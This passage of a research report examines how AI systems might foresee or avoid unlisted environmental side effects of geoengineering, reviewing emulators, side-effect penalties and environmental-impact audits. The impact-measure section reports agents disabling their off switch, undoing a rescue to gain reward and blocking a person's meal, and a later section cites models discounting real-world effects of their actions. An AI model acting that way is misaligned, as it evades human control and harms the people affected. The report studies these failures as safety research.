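The average objective left the optimiser much more freedom than the pattern objective, because many combinations of five settings produce the same average. It could select a combination that needed little cooling, which probably explains why it concentrated on the equator, where a given intervention cools land a lot. The pattern objective ruled out most of those combinations by requiring a good match everywhere on land. This is encouraging for anyone choosing a few targets, because one detailed target may protect more than several crude ones.

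The protection depended on having enough controls. With only three bands, the pattern objective still removed about three quarters of the land warming but didn't reduce the error in rainfall. But dividing the bands into 30 patches gave worse results than the original five bands, perhaps because a good solution was harder to find.

Dubey and colleagues also replayed the pattern strategy in two other models that rely partly or wholly on machine learning. It still reduced the squared error in rainfall in both, but only by a factor of about two, compared with seven in the original model over the same period.

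### What a model with imposed ocean temperatures leaves out

Dubey and colleagues warmed and cooled their model only by changing the ocean's surface temperature, not by adding carbon dioxide or reducing sunlight. Cooling the whole ocean by exactly 4°C would therefore have restored everything, including rainfall. The five bands couldn't do this perfectly, but a strategy that came close would bring most other variables back too.

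That perfect solution doesn't exist with carbon dioxide and dimmer sunlight. Bala and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which adding carbon dioxide reduced rainfall even with ocean temperatures held fixed. If Dubey and colleagues had also doubled carbon dioxide, restoring the temperature pattern would probably still have left the world with too little rain.

Dubey and colleagues' result is hard to compare with GLENS, where temperature targets did not restore rainfall, because their experiment included no extra carbon dioxide. They suggest that targeting a full temperature pattern may succeed where targeting a few summary numbers fails. That may be part of the answer, but the missing carbon dioxide could also explain much of the difference. Using the pattern objective in a model with both carbon dioxide and aerosols could help separate the two explanations.

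The experiment also holds the ocean surface at whatever temperature the optimiser chooses, however much heat that would take, so the ocean can't respond. In reality, currents would carry heat between the cooled bands, and the deep ocean would take decades or longer to adjust. Dubey and colleagues say they demonstrated a method, not a plan that anyone could deploy. Their runs lasted two or three years, too short to reveal slow effects.

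The model also can't show what happens to variables it doesn't contain, such as ozone or marine life. Some of these have little connection to temperature over land. Ocean acidification, for example, would continue even if a controller restored temperatures everywhere on land.

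## How well can AI systems foresee environmental side effects?

AI systems now forecast the weather, imitate climate models and run climate analyses on request. Many can estimate how much a chosen variable, such as rainfall, will change. Researchers have done much less to test whether these systems can identify effects that nobody has chosen to look at.

Weather forecasting is the most mature use of AI in environmental prediction. One of the ten researchers Tandon (2026) interviewed about AI in climate science, in *Experts*, pointed out that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts now issues AI forecasts alongside its conventional ones. Forecasters can check a weather model against reality every day, but Doug McNeall of the UK Met Office told Tandon that climate prediction is fundamentally different because it concerns conditions outside the observational record. Nobody has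 observed a planet cooled by stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) for decades, so an AI system has to learn about such a planet mainly from simulations.

### Climate emulators

A climate emulator is a machine-learning program that learns to reproduce the output of a conventional climate model, or the historical record, with much less computation. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* that the emulator ACE2 runs about 130 times faster than the climate model it imitates and uses about 700 times less energy per simulated year. Emulators could help people find side effects by letting them examine many more injection strategies than they can simulate now.

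Beucler and colleagues also describe the first results of a project that compares such models. Each model simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024 using observed sea surface temperatures. Several reproduced the main features of the historical atmosphere, but some underestimated the warming trend. When the researchers raised the sea surface temperatures evenly in the simulations, the models' responses diverged.

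An emulator can also do well on one variable and badly on a related one. *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (2026) found that two versions of ACE2 lost some of the land's summer "memory", roughly the tendency of past conditions to influence later ones. Checking only the temperature extremes would have missed this. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends* (2025) reports that the version trained on historical data has no explicit land component, which may partly explain the loss.

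### When carbon dioxide and temperature separate

SAI would produce an unfamiliar combination, a lot of carbon dioxide above a fairly cool surface. In the historical record the two have risen together, so an emulator can easily confuse their effects. Suppose every 100 parts per million of extra carbon dioxide has come with 1°C of ocean warming and 1.5°C of land warming. Two rules fit this record perfectly:

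land warming = 1.5 × ocean warming

land warming = 0.015 × extra carbon dioxide

Now suppose there are 200 parts per million of extra carbon dioxide, but SAI keeps the ocean at its original temperature. The ocean rule predicts no land warming, and the carbon dioxide rule predicts 3°C. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which rule is right.

*Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) describes errors of this type in earlier versions of ACE. When the researchers made the ocean 4°C warmer without adding carbon dioxide, one version predicted that the land would cool. When they held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level but let the ocean warm as it really did, the same version produced too little global warming between 1980 and 2020, only about 0.3°C. After a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, a different version warmed the lower atmosphere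 fully within about 90 days, although the ocean should have delayed the full warming for much longer.

To separate the effects of ocean warming and carbon dioxide, Clark and colleagues ran nine five-year simulations with a conventional model. The ocean warmed by 1°C a year, while carbon dioxide jumped every 30 days to a random level between one quarter and four times a central value. An emulator trained partly on these runs reproduced the response to a 4°C warmer ocean with an error of only 0.22°C. It needed about 25 percent fewer training samples than either earlier version. A similar emulator trained without the new simulations did much worse.

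So researchers could repair this failure with little effort once they knew which combinations were missing. But the new emulator has no input for aerosols, so it can't simulate SAI directly. In one of four 1,000-year runs, the water in the stratosphere also fell almost to zero in year 506, and the simulated planet then warmed by 1.6°C over about eight years. Clark and colleagues don't yet know why this happened.

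Beucler and colleagues recommend making every influence on the climate a separate input that researchers can vary independently. They warn that a purely data-driven model trained on the historical record could fail when influences that used to change together no longer do, as would happen under geoengineering. One alternative is to keep the physical equations for radiation and energy conservation, and use machine learning only for processes such as small-scale turbulence. Several members of Beucler's group develop such models, so they have some stake in the argument, but Clark and colleagues' results support the warning.

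### Tests on SAI

Womack, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation*, trained a simple emulator on six standard emissions pathways and tested it on a scenario in which sulphur injection limits warming. The emulator predicted global temperature well until the injections began, then predicted too little warming. It had learned to overestimate sulphur's cooling effect from the standard pathways, in which emissions of different substances rise and fall together.

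Another emulator did very well on the same scenario, but Womack and colleagues had tuned its training data partly on geoengineering scenarios. The underlying climate model was also very simple. It treated sulphur as ordinary pollution in the lower atmosphere, so the test needed unrealistically large emissions to produce the required cooling. The size of the error in this stress test is therefore weak evidence of how large it would be for real stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI).

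*Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation* (Irvin, Han and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic simulations, with more than 33,000 simulated years from ten climate models, including 39 SAI experiments. The SAI experiment from one British model was withheld. The paper's emulator had an error of 0.561 on an ordinary scenario from that model and 0.727 on the withheld SAI scenario, about 30 percent higher. For an older type of neural network, the error rose by 47 percent. The new emulator was least accurate near the start of the SAI scenario.

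This is a decent result, but the emulator had already trained on SAI runs from other climate models, so the test shows that it can transfer what it learned from one climate model to another. It doesn't show how the emulator would handle a type of intervention missing from its training data.

Planners will also want local detail, such as how SAI would affect the heaviest rainstorms. Dong, Hurrell and Barnes (2026), in *Precipitation diffusion downscaling and application to out-of-distribution simulations*, trained a model to turn coarse rainfall maps of the United States into fine ones. The fine maps suggest that, averaged over the country, SAI could nearly halve the increase in rainfall on the wettest day of the year, with much smaller benefits in the Mid-Atlantic and the Pacific Northwest. For the historical period, average rainfall in the fine maps was within 5 percent of the target. But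 there were no high-resolution SAI runs of the same climate model to check the SAI maps against.

Accuracy also depends on the training data. Wang, Visioni and colleagues (2026) tested a similar technique on several emissions pathways and solar geoengineering scenarios, and found that a model trained only on historical data was substantially less accurate. Dong and colleagues included future warming in their training data, which should help, but they didn't include SAI.

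Even a stable simulation can be wrong. *Emulating the Forced Response of Climate Models with Generative Machine Learning* (Clyne, Kaltenborn and colleagues, 2026) says that its emulator stays physically consistent under strong extrapolation. Yet *GCMagicc v1* (2026) describes what appears to be the same emulator drifting about 2°C too warm by 2100 in a very high-emissions scenario. *LUCIE-3D* (2025) also reports that its emulator incompletely represents natural variations in the stratosphere, where SAI would put the particles.

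More accurate emulators would still predict only the variables that their designers include. Irvin and colleagues' emulator predicts temperature and rainfall. Reflective's research roadmap for SAI includes plans for emulators that also cover effects such as fire risk and crop responses. These additions would be useful, but somebody has to think of each one. Errors in the variables an emulator does include could also make a poor strategy score well in an optimiser like the one Dubey and colleagues used.

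### Language models that run climate analyses

A language model has no fixed set of output variables, so it could in principle mention any harm that people can describe. Researchers have mostly tested whether these models can carry out analyses that scientists already know how to do.

EarthLink is an AI agent that takes a question in ordinary language, plans an analysis, finds climate data, writes and runs code, and explains the result. In *EarthLink*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had five climate scientists score the agent's work on 36 tasks, such as estimating how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. The scientists judged 16 of the results practically useful, comparable to a junior researcher's work. EarthLink ran on language models from early 2025, so the score is weak evidence of what current models can do.

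In one demonstration, EarthLink went from temperature projections to possible effects on crops and public health. This demonstration came closest to foreseeing side effects, but Guo and colleagues call it illustrative and didn't compare its answers with later events. They describe the system's reasoning as "fundamentally interpolative", meaning it combines existing knowledge and methods and can't derive new physical theories. That limit might matter less here than it sounds, because people could have foreseen many of the surprises in past environmental interventions by connecting facts they already knew, without any new theory.

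*ClimAgent* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with 150 specialised tools and 30 databases. On the researchers' own benchmark, which includes causal analysis and policy questions, it scored 40 percent better than language models working without the system. They built the benchmark from 1,000 publications and official reports, using a language model to extract the main steps of each solution. This reasonably tests whether an agent can reproduce good analysis, but an agent that noticed a harm missing from the original report might get no credit for it.

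### Environmental calculations

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence on calculation. It tested models on 436 atmospheric science problems from 13 textbooks, requiring each model to write a program that computed the answer. Answers within 5 percent of the reference value counted as correct. The best model, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, got 97.6 percent right, and the weakest general-purpose model got 41.1 percent. Changing the numbers or rewording the questions made little difference to the scores, which suggests that the models weren't simply remembering the textbooks.

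Ran and colleagues found that even the strongest models did poorly when a problem's conditions ruled out the usual method. The models often used it anyway, sometimes after explicit instructions not to. Given the top score, such problems must be a small part of the benchmark, but they could be a much larger part of the work on a new intervention, where people may not know which familiar assumptions still hold.

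Multiple-choice tests made the models look better than they were. On a separate set of 670 problems, one configuration of GPT-5.5 chose the right option 80 percent of the time but computed the right answer only 50 percent of the time. Lucky guesses explain part of the difference. With four options, the correction for guessing is

(0.80 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.73.

Faulty answer keys explain some of the rest, but a gap of 12 to 27 points remained across the models after Ran and colleagues removed them. Something similar may happen with side effects. A model that correctly assesses every harm listed on a form might not think of those harms without it, and a test that supplies the list can't measure whether it would.

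### Environmental reviews

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their proposed actions, and to write an environmental impact statement for major actions with significant effects. These statements can be extremely long, so software that searches them and helps with drafting could save officials a lot of time.

*Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (2024) tests language models on questions about environmental review documents. GPT-4 and NEPA experts produced the questions together, each with an answer and the relevant passage. In China, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* from real enforcement cases and regulatory standards. Its 2,521 test items cover work before, during and after enforcement. Models had difficulty reasoning from evidence, and larger models did not reliably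 overcome this.

Both benchmarks test useful skills, but a model could answer every question about an impact statement correctly without noticing that the statement left out an important species. Old statements also record what assessors expected and usually not what happened, so a system trained only on them might become very good at predicting what an assessor would write without learning to predict the actual effects.

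### Has anyone tested foresight directly?

A direct test would describe an intervention as people understood it beforehand, ask a model to predict its side effects, and compare the answers with what scientists later observed. We found no published test of this kind for environmental interventions, though a small one may exist.

The closest comparable test comes from AI research. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), language models predicted how much untried changes would improve a measured result. Records of earlier experiments in the same setting improved the predictions in all five settings, raising the correlation between predicted and actual rankings by 0.27 on average. The models also beat two simple statistical methods that used the same records. But the models were told which result to predict, while someone assessing an ocean project also has to work out what to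 measure and has far fewer earlier experiments to learn from.

Famous disasters would make poor test questions, because current models have learned about cane toads from thousands of documents. Researchers could instead ask about experiments whose results came out after a model's training ended, or experiments that are still under way. For instance, they could record a model's predictions now for the WHOI study of alkalinity and lobster larvae, then check them when the study ends.

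Scoring models only on how many side effects they catch would favor long lists. Suppose scientists eventually observe five side effects of a project. One model names ten possible effects, including two of the five, while another names 500, including four. The longer list catches more, but a regulator would have to investigate 125 suggestions for each real effect, versus five for the shorter list. Asking for probabilities or limiting the number of answers would make the comparison fairer. Even then, a correct prediction would look like a false alarm if nobody had measured the effect.

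### Wide reading and missing measurements

AI may help find side effects that researchers miss, because knowledge about one intervention is often scattered across several fields. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius et al., 2025) argues that AI can find relationships that were previously too complex or "too interdisciplinary, to tackle". Google DeepMind partly funded the report and employs two of its contributors, but the argument is plausible. For example, researchers had studied solar storms and SAI separately for years before Tang and Kemp connected them. A language model can go through thousands of such combinations cheaply, but people would then have to decide which ones deserve an experiment.

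The domoic acid found in old iron-fertilisation samples shows how drawing on a wide literature could both help and mislead an AI system. In 2002, a system with access to research on the toxic coastal species might well have suggested testing the samples. But it could also have confidently repeated the belief that the oceanic species were harmless, because no published measurements contradicted it.

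AI systems may overlook harms that researchers didn't measure. A paper can report no harm because the harm didn't occur or because nobody looked for it, and a system that learns from summaries may not distinguish the two. It would help if the system also read the methods, which usually show what the researchers measured and for how long. It could then point out, for example, that a trial counted larvae but didn't track their growth.

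No amount of reading could have revealed the hantavirus risk from Montana's gall flies in 1970, when the disease was still unknown.

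## How could an AI system avoid harms that nobody listed?

Designers can't list every harm an AI system should avoid, but they may be able to build a system that avoids unlisted harms. Researchers have tried penalising large changes of any kind, forbidding every change that people haven't approved, keeping the system unsure about what people value, and training general judgement. Most tests so far have used small simulated worlds or everyday tasks, so predicting how these designs would cope with an ocean or a climate requires some extrapolation.

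### Penalising changes of any kind

Impact measures penalise any large change to the world, whether or not anybody has called it harmful. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) bases one such measure on the observation that serious damage usually affects many goals at once. Breaking a factory's equipment, for example, makes it harder to produce anything there. So an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a varied set of goals will probably also preserve things that people forgot to mention.

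Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals alongside its main task. It then replaces the ordinary reward R with

R(s, a) − λ × (sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|) / (sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅)).

Here s is the current state, a is an action and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is the best score the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i after choosing a or ∅, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

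Suppose an agent could score 10 on each of three auxiliary goals after doing nothing. After a slow treatment for acidic seawater, it could score 10, 9 and 10, and after a fast reaction it could score 2, 4 and 12. On the main task, the slow treatment scores 1 and the fast reaction scores 1.2. If λ is 1, the penalty is the total change in the auxiliary scores divided by 30, their sum after doing nothing. The slow treatment then scores 1 − 1/30, or 0.97, and the fast reaction scores 1.2 − 16/30, or 0.67. The agent chooses the slow treatment, although nobody has told it what harm the fast reaction would do.

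The penalty applies to gains in the agent's ability to achieve goals as well as losses, partly to discourage it from disabling its off switch. Disabling the switch would make the agent better able to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would allow it.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in tiny grid worlds where an agent could do damage by, for example, pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner or bumping into a person. An agent with no penalty did both, but the AUP agent avoided them with as few as five random auxiliary goals. However, the successful version looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version that compared only its immediate options disabled its off switch, because the penalty missed most of the delayed effect. An AI system intervening in the ocean might have to look decades ahead with a much worse model.

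Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured lost options instead. They gave a state a reachability of 0.99ᴺ if the agent could get there in N steps, and 0 if it couldn't get there at all. Relative reachability is then

the average, over all states x, of max(R(baseline, x) − R(now, x), 0),

where R(now, x) is the reachability of x from the current state and R(baseline, x) is its reachability from the baseline. An older measure asked only whether the agent could return to the baseline, so breaking a hundred vases cost no more than breaking one. Relative reachability penalises the hundred more heavily because it puts more states out of reach. The exact calculation covers every pair of states, though, and a world with a billion states has 10¹⁸ pairs.

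AUP was easier to scale up. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested it in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earned points for creating or removing certain cells, but its reward gave it no reason to leave the green ones alone. The table compares AUP with the same learning method without a penalty.

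| Task | Reward with AUP | Disturbance of green cells with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Create cells, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Create cells, more green cells present | Lower | 63% |
| Remove cells | About the same | About 75% |

These are good results for a method that used a single, automatically generated auxiliary goal, but they vary a lot between tasks. When the researchers made the penalty strong enough, the agent stopped moving.

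*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language-model agents. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and strengthens the penalty after failures. This should work best where failures are common and small enough to learn from, and climate engineering fits those conditions poorly.

The penalty's effect also depends on whose options it protects. AUP preserves the agent's own ability to reach goals. A machine doesn't breathe, so with the wrong auxiliary goals, losing a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen might hardly affect its score. *Be Considerate* (2021) instead takes account of effects on other agents.

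### What counts as no change on a warming planet?

Every impact measure needs a baseline, the state of the world against which it measures change. Suppose an SAI programme begins when warming is 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels and holds it there for 30 years. Without the programme, warming would have reached 2.5°C.

| Baseline | World that counts as "no impact" in year 30 | Temperature in that world |
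|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the programme began | 1.5°C |
| Inaction | The world if the programme had never run | 2.5°C |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the programme stopped now | 1.5°C, then rising quickly towards 2.5°C |

If impact is measured against inaction, the intended 1°C of cooling counts as an impact, and so does everything the cooling saves. If a coral reef would have died without the cooling, a penalty that counts gains as well as losses could favour a plan that cools the planet but still lets the reef die.

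This baseline can also encourage an agent to undo its own work. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. With several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing. An SAI agent with a one-off reward for reaching a target temperature would have a similar reason to stop injecting afterwards, causing a termination shock. Rewarding it for each year at the target would weaken that incentive.

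The inaction baseline can still help compare plans. If every candidate plan cools the planet by 1°C, each incurs roughly the same penalty for the cooling, so the measure can favour the one with the fewest other effects. But people would have to set λ low enough to permit a planetary change and high enough to discourage, say, drying out the Amazon.

Measuring against the starting state removes the penalty for holding the temperature steady, but it also penalizes the agent for changes other people make. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish, but it took the sushi off the belt to stop the person from eating it. The ozone layer is slowly recovering from CFCs, and an agent that had to keep the atmosphere as it found it would have a reason to slow that recovery. Sulphate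 particles could help it do so. It might also gain by stopping farmers from changing crops or countries from replanting forests.

The SafeLife experiments also tested a simple penalty on any difference from the starting state. In two of the three tasks where little else was changing, agents trained with this penalty disturbed fewer green cells than AUP agents did. When new cells appeared at random, a situation much more like a warming planet, the agent with the simple penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

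Both research groups preferred stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It passed the vase and sushi tests. For SAI, it would compare injecting this year with stopping this year. The particles fall out so soon that one more injection would mainly delay the effects of stopping for a short time. Each injection would therefore incur only a small penalty, even as the masked warming kept growing. By year 30, the baseline would include the termination shock, and the agent would never have been penalized for helping to create that danger.

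Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar problem with a car on a winding road. Doing nothing always leads to a crash, so an agent judged against that baseline incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest that "following the road" would be a better baseline, but say it is hard to define without reference to a particular task. For the climate, people would first have to agree on a baseline. Some might want to keep today's temperature, while others might prefer to reverse past warming or only slow future warming.

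### Asking permission for each change

An ordinary list of side constraints allows anything it doesn't forbid. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, reverse this default. Their agent treats everything as fixed except what people have said it may change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proposed holding unmentioned attributes fixed, but Zhang, Durfee and Singh's agent can ask for exceptions.

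In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch across a building. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and other routes involve moving boxes or opening a door. The robot works out its best plan for each possible set of answers about which changes are allowed. It then considers asking only about things that at least one of those plans would change, so it doesn't ask about a box that is out of the way.

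Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. In each trial, the robot could ask one question about a limited number of carpets. Their algorithm found the question with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the most the robot could lose by not asking a better one, and was faster than checking every possible question.

That robot already had one permitted route. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers a robot that has none, and must either find one or prove that none exists. The order of its questions matters. Suppose one route would dirty carpets 1 and 2, and the other would dirty carpets 1 and 3. There is a 50 percent chance that the owner allows the robot to dirty carpet 1, and a 60 percent chance for each of the others.

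If the robot asks about carpet 1 first, half the time the answer is no and it can give up. Otherwise it asks about carpet 2, and then about carpet 3 only if the second answer is no. The expected number of questions is

1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7.

Starting with carpet 2, because the owner is more likely to allow it, takes 2.24 questions on average.

This design would have handled Russell's acidification story well, as long as oxygen was in the machine's model, because the machine would have needed permission to use up the oxygen even though nobody had thought to forbid it. But Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly how its actions change the world and that somebody has supplied the list of features. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) discusses an agent that pushes a box over a rug without knowing that this will dirty the rug, and so has no reason to ask first.

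They also assume that features stay the same unless the robot changes them. Their rule excludes any plan that leads to a state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. On a warming planet, sea ice and rainfall will change no matter what the agent does, so every plan breaks the rule, including doing nothing. Designers could forbid only the changes that the agent causes, but they would again need a baseline to identify those changes.

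Even without this problem, SAI probably has no more than about eight degrees of freedom, so no programme could hold hundreds of features still. A truthful agent would report that no permitted plan exists, which might be very useful because people would then have to decide which changes to accept. Finding the best questions to ask is also difficult when there are many features, because forty relevant features can be free, locked or unknown in about 10¹⁹ combinations. Zhang and colleagues did find shortcuts that came close to the best method in tests where the features were 10 to 14 carpets.

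Asking permission also doesn't prevent a harm that the people giving permission don't know about. In 1958, the Chinese government would have given a machine permission to remove sparrows. In 2002, oceanographers might reasonably have approved a bloom of open-ocean *Pseudo-nitzschia*, which was thought to be harmless.

### Keeping the system uncertain about what people value

Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about the true objective, rather than giving them a fixed one. He expects this uncertainty to make them more deferential and easier to control.

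Researchers usually study this idea through assistance games, in which a human and a machine share a reward but only the human knows what it depends on. The machine learns about the reward from the human's actions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the framework to an assistant that can also ask questions, and counts the effort of reading and answering them as a burden on the user.

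Suppose an ocean treatment would destroy a seabed community. The treatment is worth 10 if people don't mind the loss and −200 if they do, and the machine estimates a 10 percent chance that they mind. Asking them first lowers the value of the outcome by 1, and the machine will cancel the treatment if they object.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Go ahead without asking | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 |
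| Do nothing | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 |

The machine would ask people before acting unless the chance that they would object were below 0.5 percent. Below that threshold, the expected loss from a mistake would be smaller than the inconvenience of asking. This spares people the hundreds of trivial questions they might have to answer under the previous design.

An agent that is uncertain about its objective can sometimes avoid harms that nobody listed. Krakovna and colleagues discuss inverse reward design, in which an agent considers other objectives that fit the one it received during training. If oxygen never varied in the training simulations, an objective that values oxygen would have produced the same scores as one that ignores it. The agent couldn't tell which was right, so it would have a reason to leave the oxygen alone. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this doesn't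 help if the objective was already wrong in the training environment.

However, a machine can only be uncertain about possibilities that its designers allow for. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier assistance games mostly had about ten or fewer possible goals, and introduces one with about 10⁴⁰⁰. Even a set that large could leave out something important, because 1,329 yes-or-no preferences are enough to produce that many combinations. If none of them concerns the fat reserves of copepods, the machine gives no weight to the possibility that people care about those reserves, and it will never ask about them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) also starts from a fixed set of possible preferences. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues cite this dependence on a correct description of human preferences as a weakness that AUP avoids.

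Assistance games also tend to involve one human who already knows the objective, as in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026). That assumption is reasonable when someone wants help in the kitchen, but no one already knows the objective for the deep ocean, and the people affected by a planetary project would disagree with each other. A machine could learn exactly what one ministry wanted and still do great harm in other countries.

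### Training judgement instead of rules

Language models have learned from an enormous amount of writing about what people care about, so developers may not need to describe every preference. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies partly on this. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behaviour that the company wants its models to have. They generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules often don't cover every situation.

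Anthropic also worries about what a model learns from a rule. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the person, Claude might come to care more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

Askell and colleagues' concept of "background desiderata" comes closest to addressing unlisted effects. These are standards that a request leaves unstated and that the person might not mention even when asked about their goals. In their example, a programmer probably doesn't want Claude to switch to a different programming language. Similarly, someone who asks for a cure for ocean acidification wants to keep breathing, and a current model would very likely understand that.

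Good judgement should prevent many harms that are missing from a list only because they seemed too obvious to write down, but it can't supply facts that nobody has. A system with excellent values wouldn't have known that glass microspheres make juvenile copepods lose fat, although it might have recommended a test long enough to find out.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that rules are more predictable than judgement, make violations easier to identify and make a model harder to manipulate. They think rules make the most sense when errors would be very serious, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. Planetary interventions clearly meet the first condition. They could easily meet the third, since a company paid per tonne of carbon would have a reason to talk the system into a larger project. So even people who usually prefer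 judgement have grounds for some firm rules here, and the constitution includes a few things that Claude should never do.

The constitution is also a statement of intentions, and according to its introduction, Claude's behaviour might not always match them. A system's judgement is harder to check than its compliance with rules. An inspector can measure whether a programme released too much sulphur, but experts could argue for years about whether a system gave enough weight to rainfall in the Amazon.

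### Limits on speed, scale and authority

All of these designs can fail because of a bad forecast, a missing variable or a mistaken answer. Limiting what a system can do may therefore matter more than improving what it aims for. A cap on the tonnes of sulphur released each year is still a side constraint, but it applies to an action, so people can check compliance without forecasting the effects.

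Speed matters because harms take time to appear. If a harm takes five years to detect, a programme that doubles every year will be 32 times its original size by then, compared with 1.6 times for one that grows by 10 percent a year. A limit on speed would also have constrained the reinforcement-learning program that learned to start with a large dose.

Keeping an intervention small limits the damage from a mistake that nobody has noticed yet. A machine with only enough catalyst to treat one harbour could do serious local harm, but it couldn't use up a quarter of the world's oxygen.

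People could limit a system's authority by letting it plan and run simulations while keeping control of the aircraft, ships and money themselves. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models had tended to discount evidence that their actions were having real effects, and that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents. A system that had learned climate control mostly in simulations might make a similar mistake, so its operators shouldn't rely on it to recognise when its actions affect the real planet.

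These limits have drawbacks. Greenhouse gases keep accumulating while a slow programme grows, and another country might run a faster one. Human approval offers little protection if officials approve whatever the system recommends. Limiting a programme's scale does not prevent every harm, because released organisms such as the cane toad can breed, and some harms appear only once a programme is large.

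Staged trials raise the limits step by step, and somebody has to decide when to take each step. After ten years of small injections without visible harm, the operators would probably want a larger programme. Whether the lack of visible harm was a good reason to expand would depend on what people had measured.

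## Which assessment practices have caught effects that nobody had listed?

A reasonable test of an assessment practice is whether it has found a harm early or changed a decision. Two practices from earlier cases do fairly well. Host-specificity tests have led officials to refuse risky insects, and the Arctic Ice Project's toxicity tests produced evidence against using its own glass. Most large projects rely on environmental impact statements, which are more general and consist mainly of long lists of forecasts.

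### Comparing impact statements with outcomes

Researchers can audit these forecasts once a project is running. Paul Culhane did this for American impact statements in 1987, and Ralf Buckley did it for Australian ones in 1991. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) covered British developments in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*. Maest and Kuipers audited only water quality, in *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hard Rock Mines*, and Lintott, Richardson and colleagues audited only bat casualties, in *Ecological impact assessments fail to reduce risk of bat casualties*.

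| Audit | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Culhane | 239 forecasts from 29 US statements | 30% clearly close to the outcome; almost as many accurate mainly because they were vague |
| Buckley | 181 Australian statements | Numerical predictions 44% accurate on average |
| Wood and colleagues | 865 predictions from 28 UK projects | 488 testable; 79% of those accurate or nearly accurate |
| Maest and Kuipers | 25 US metal mines | 76% exceeded water quality limits because of mining |
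| Lintott and colleagues | 29 UK wind farms | Bats died at half of the 18 sites where assessors expected no significant harm or saw no need for a survey |

Buckley scored each prediction by how close it came to the measured result, so a forecast of 44 tonnes of dust from a mine that released 100 would score 44 percent. His 44 percent figure is the average of these scores, not the share of predictions that came true. Accuracy averaged 33 percent where the damage was worse than predicted and 53 percent in the other cases. His sample size comes from Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*.

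Vague wording makes forecasts look better than they are, because almost any outcome fits a forecast that traffic "may increase somewhat". Wood and colleagues set aside 377 of 865 predictions as untestable, some because they were vague and others because data were missing or it was too early to tell. They could therefore confirm fewer than half of the predictions.

Culhane found very few impacts that the statements had missed altogether, and Wood and colleagues counted only six across 28 projects. EIANZ's *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from a professional body in Australia and New Zealand, says assessors rarely miss an impact entirely, although they often misjudge its size. For ordinary construction projects, this is evidence against the view that lists usually leave out the important harms, but it is weaker than it looks because auditors start from the forecasts and mostly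 look for what the forecasts mention. Site visits and interviews would reveal a noisy road, but probably not an increase in the number of mice carrying a virus.

The bat deaths were mostly a forecasting failure. The law protects bats, so assessors knew to consider them. But bats may be attracted to turbines, perhaps by the ultrasound they emit or by insects gathering around them, and a survey done before the turbines are built can't measure that. Assessors also did most surveys at ground level. Lintott and colleagues found the deaths by visiting the finished wind farms. At some sites that assessors had thought safe, turbines were killing up to 64 bats a month in late summer and autumn. The highest death rate was at a site where assessors had recognised a significant risk and planned measures to reduce it.

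Checks after construction can also change how people run a project. Some operators in mainland Europe use bat activity recorded at the finished site, together with weather data, to decide when to stop their turbines.

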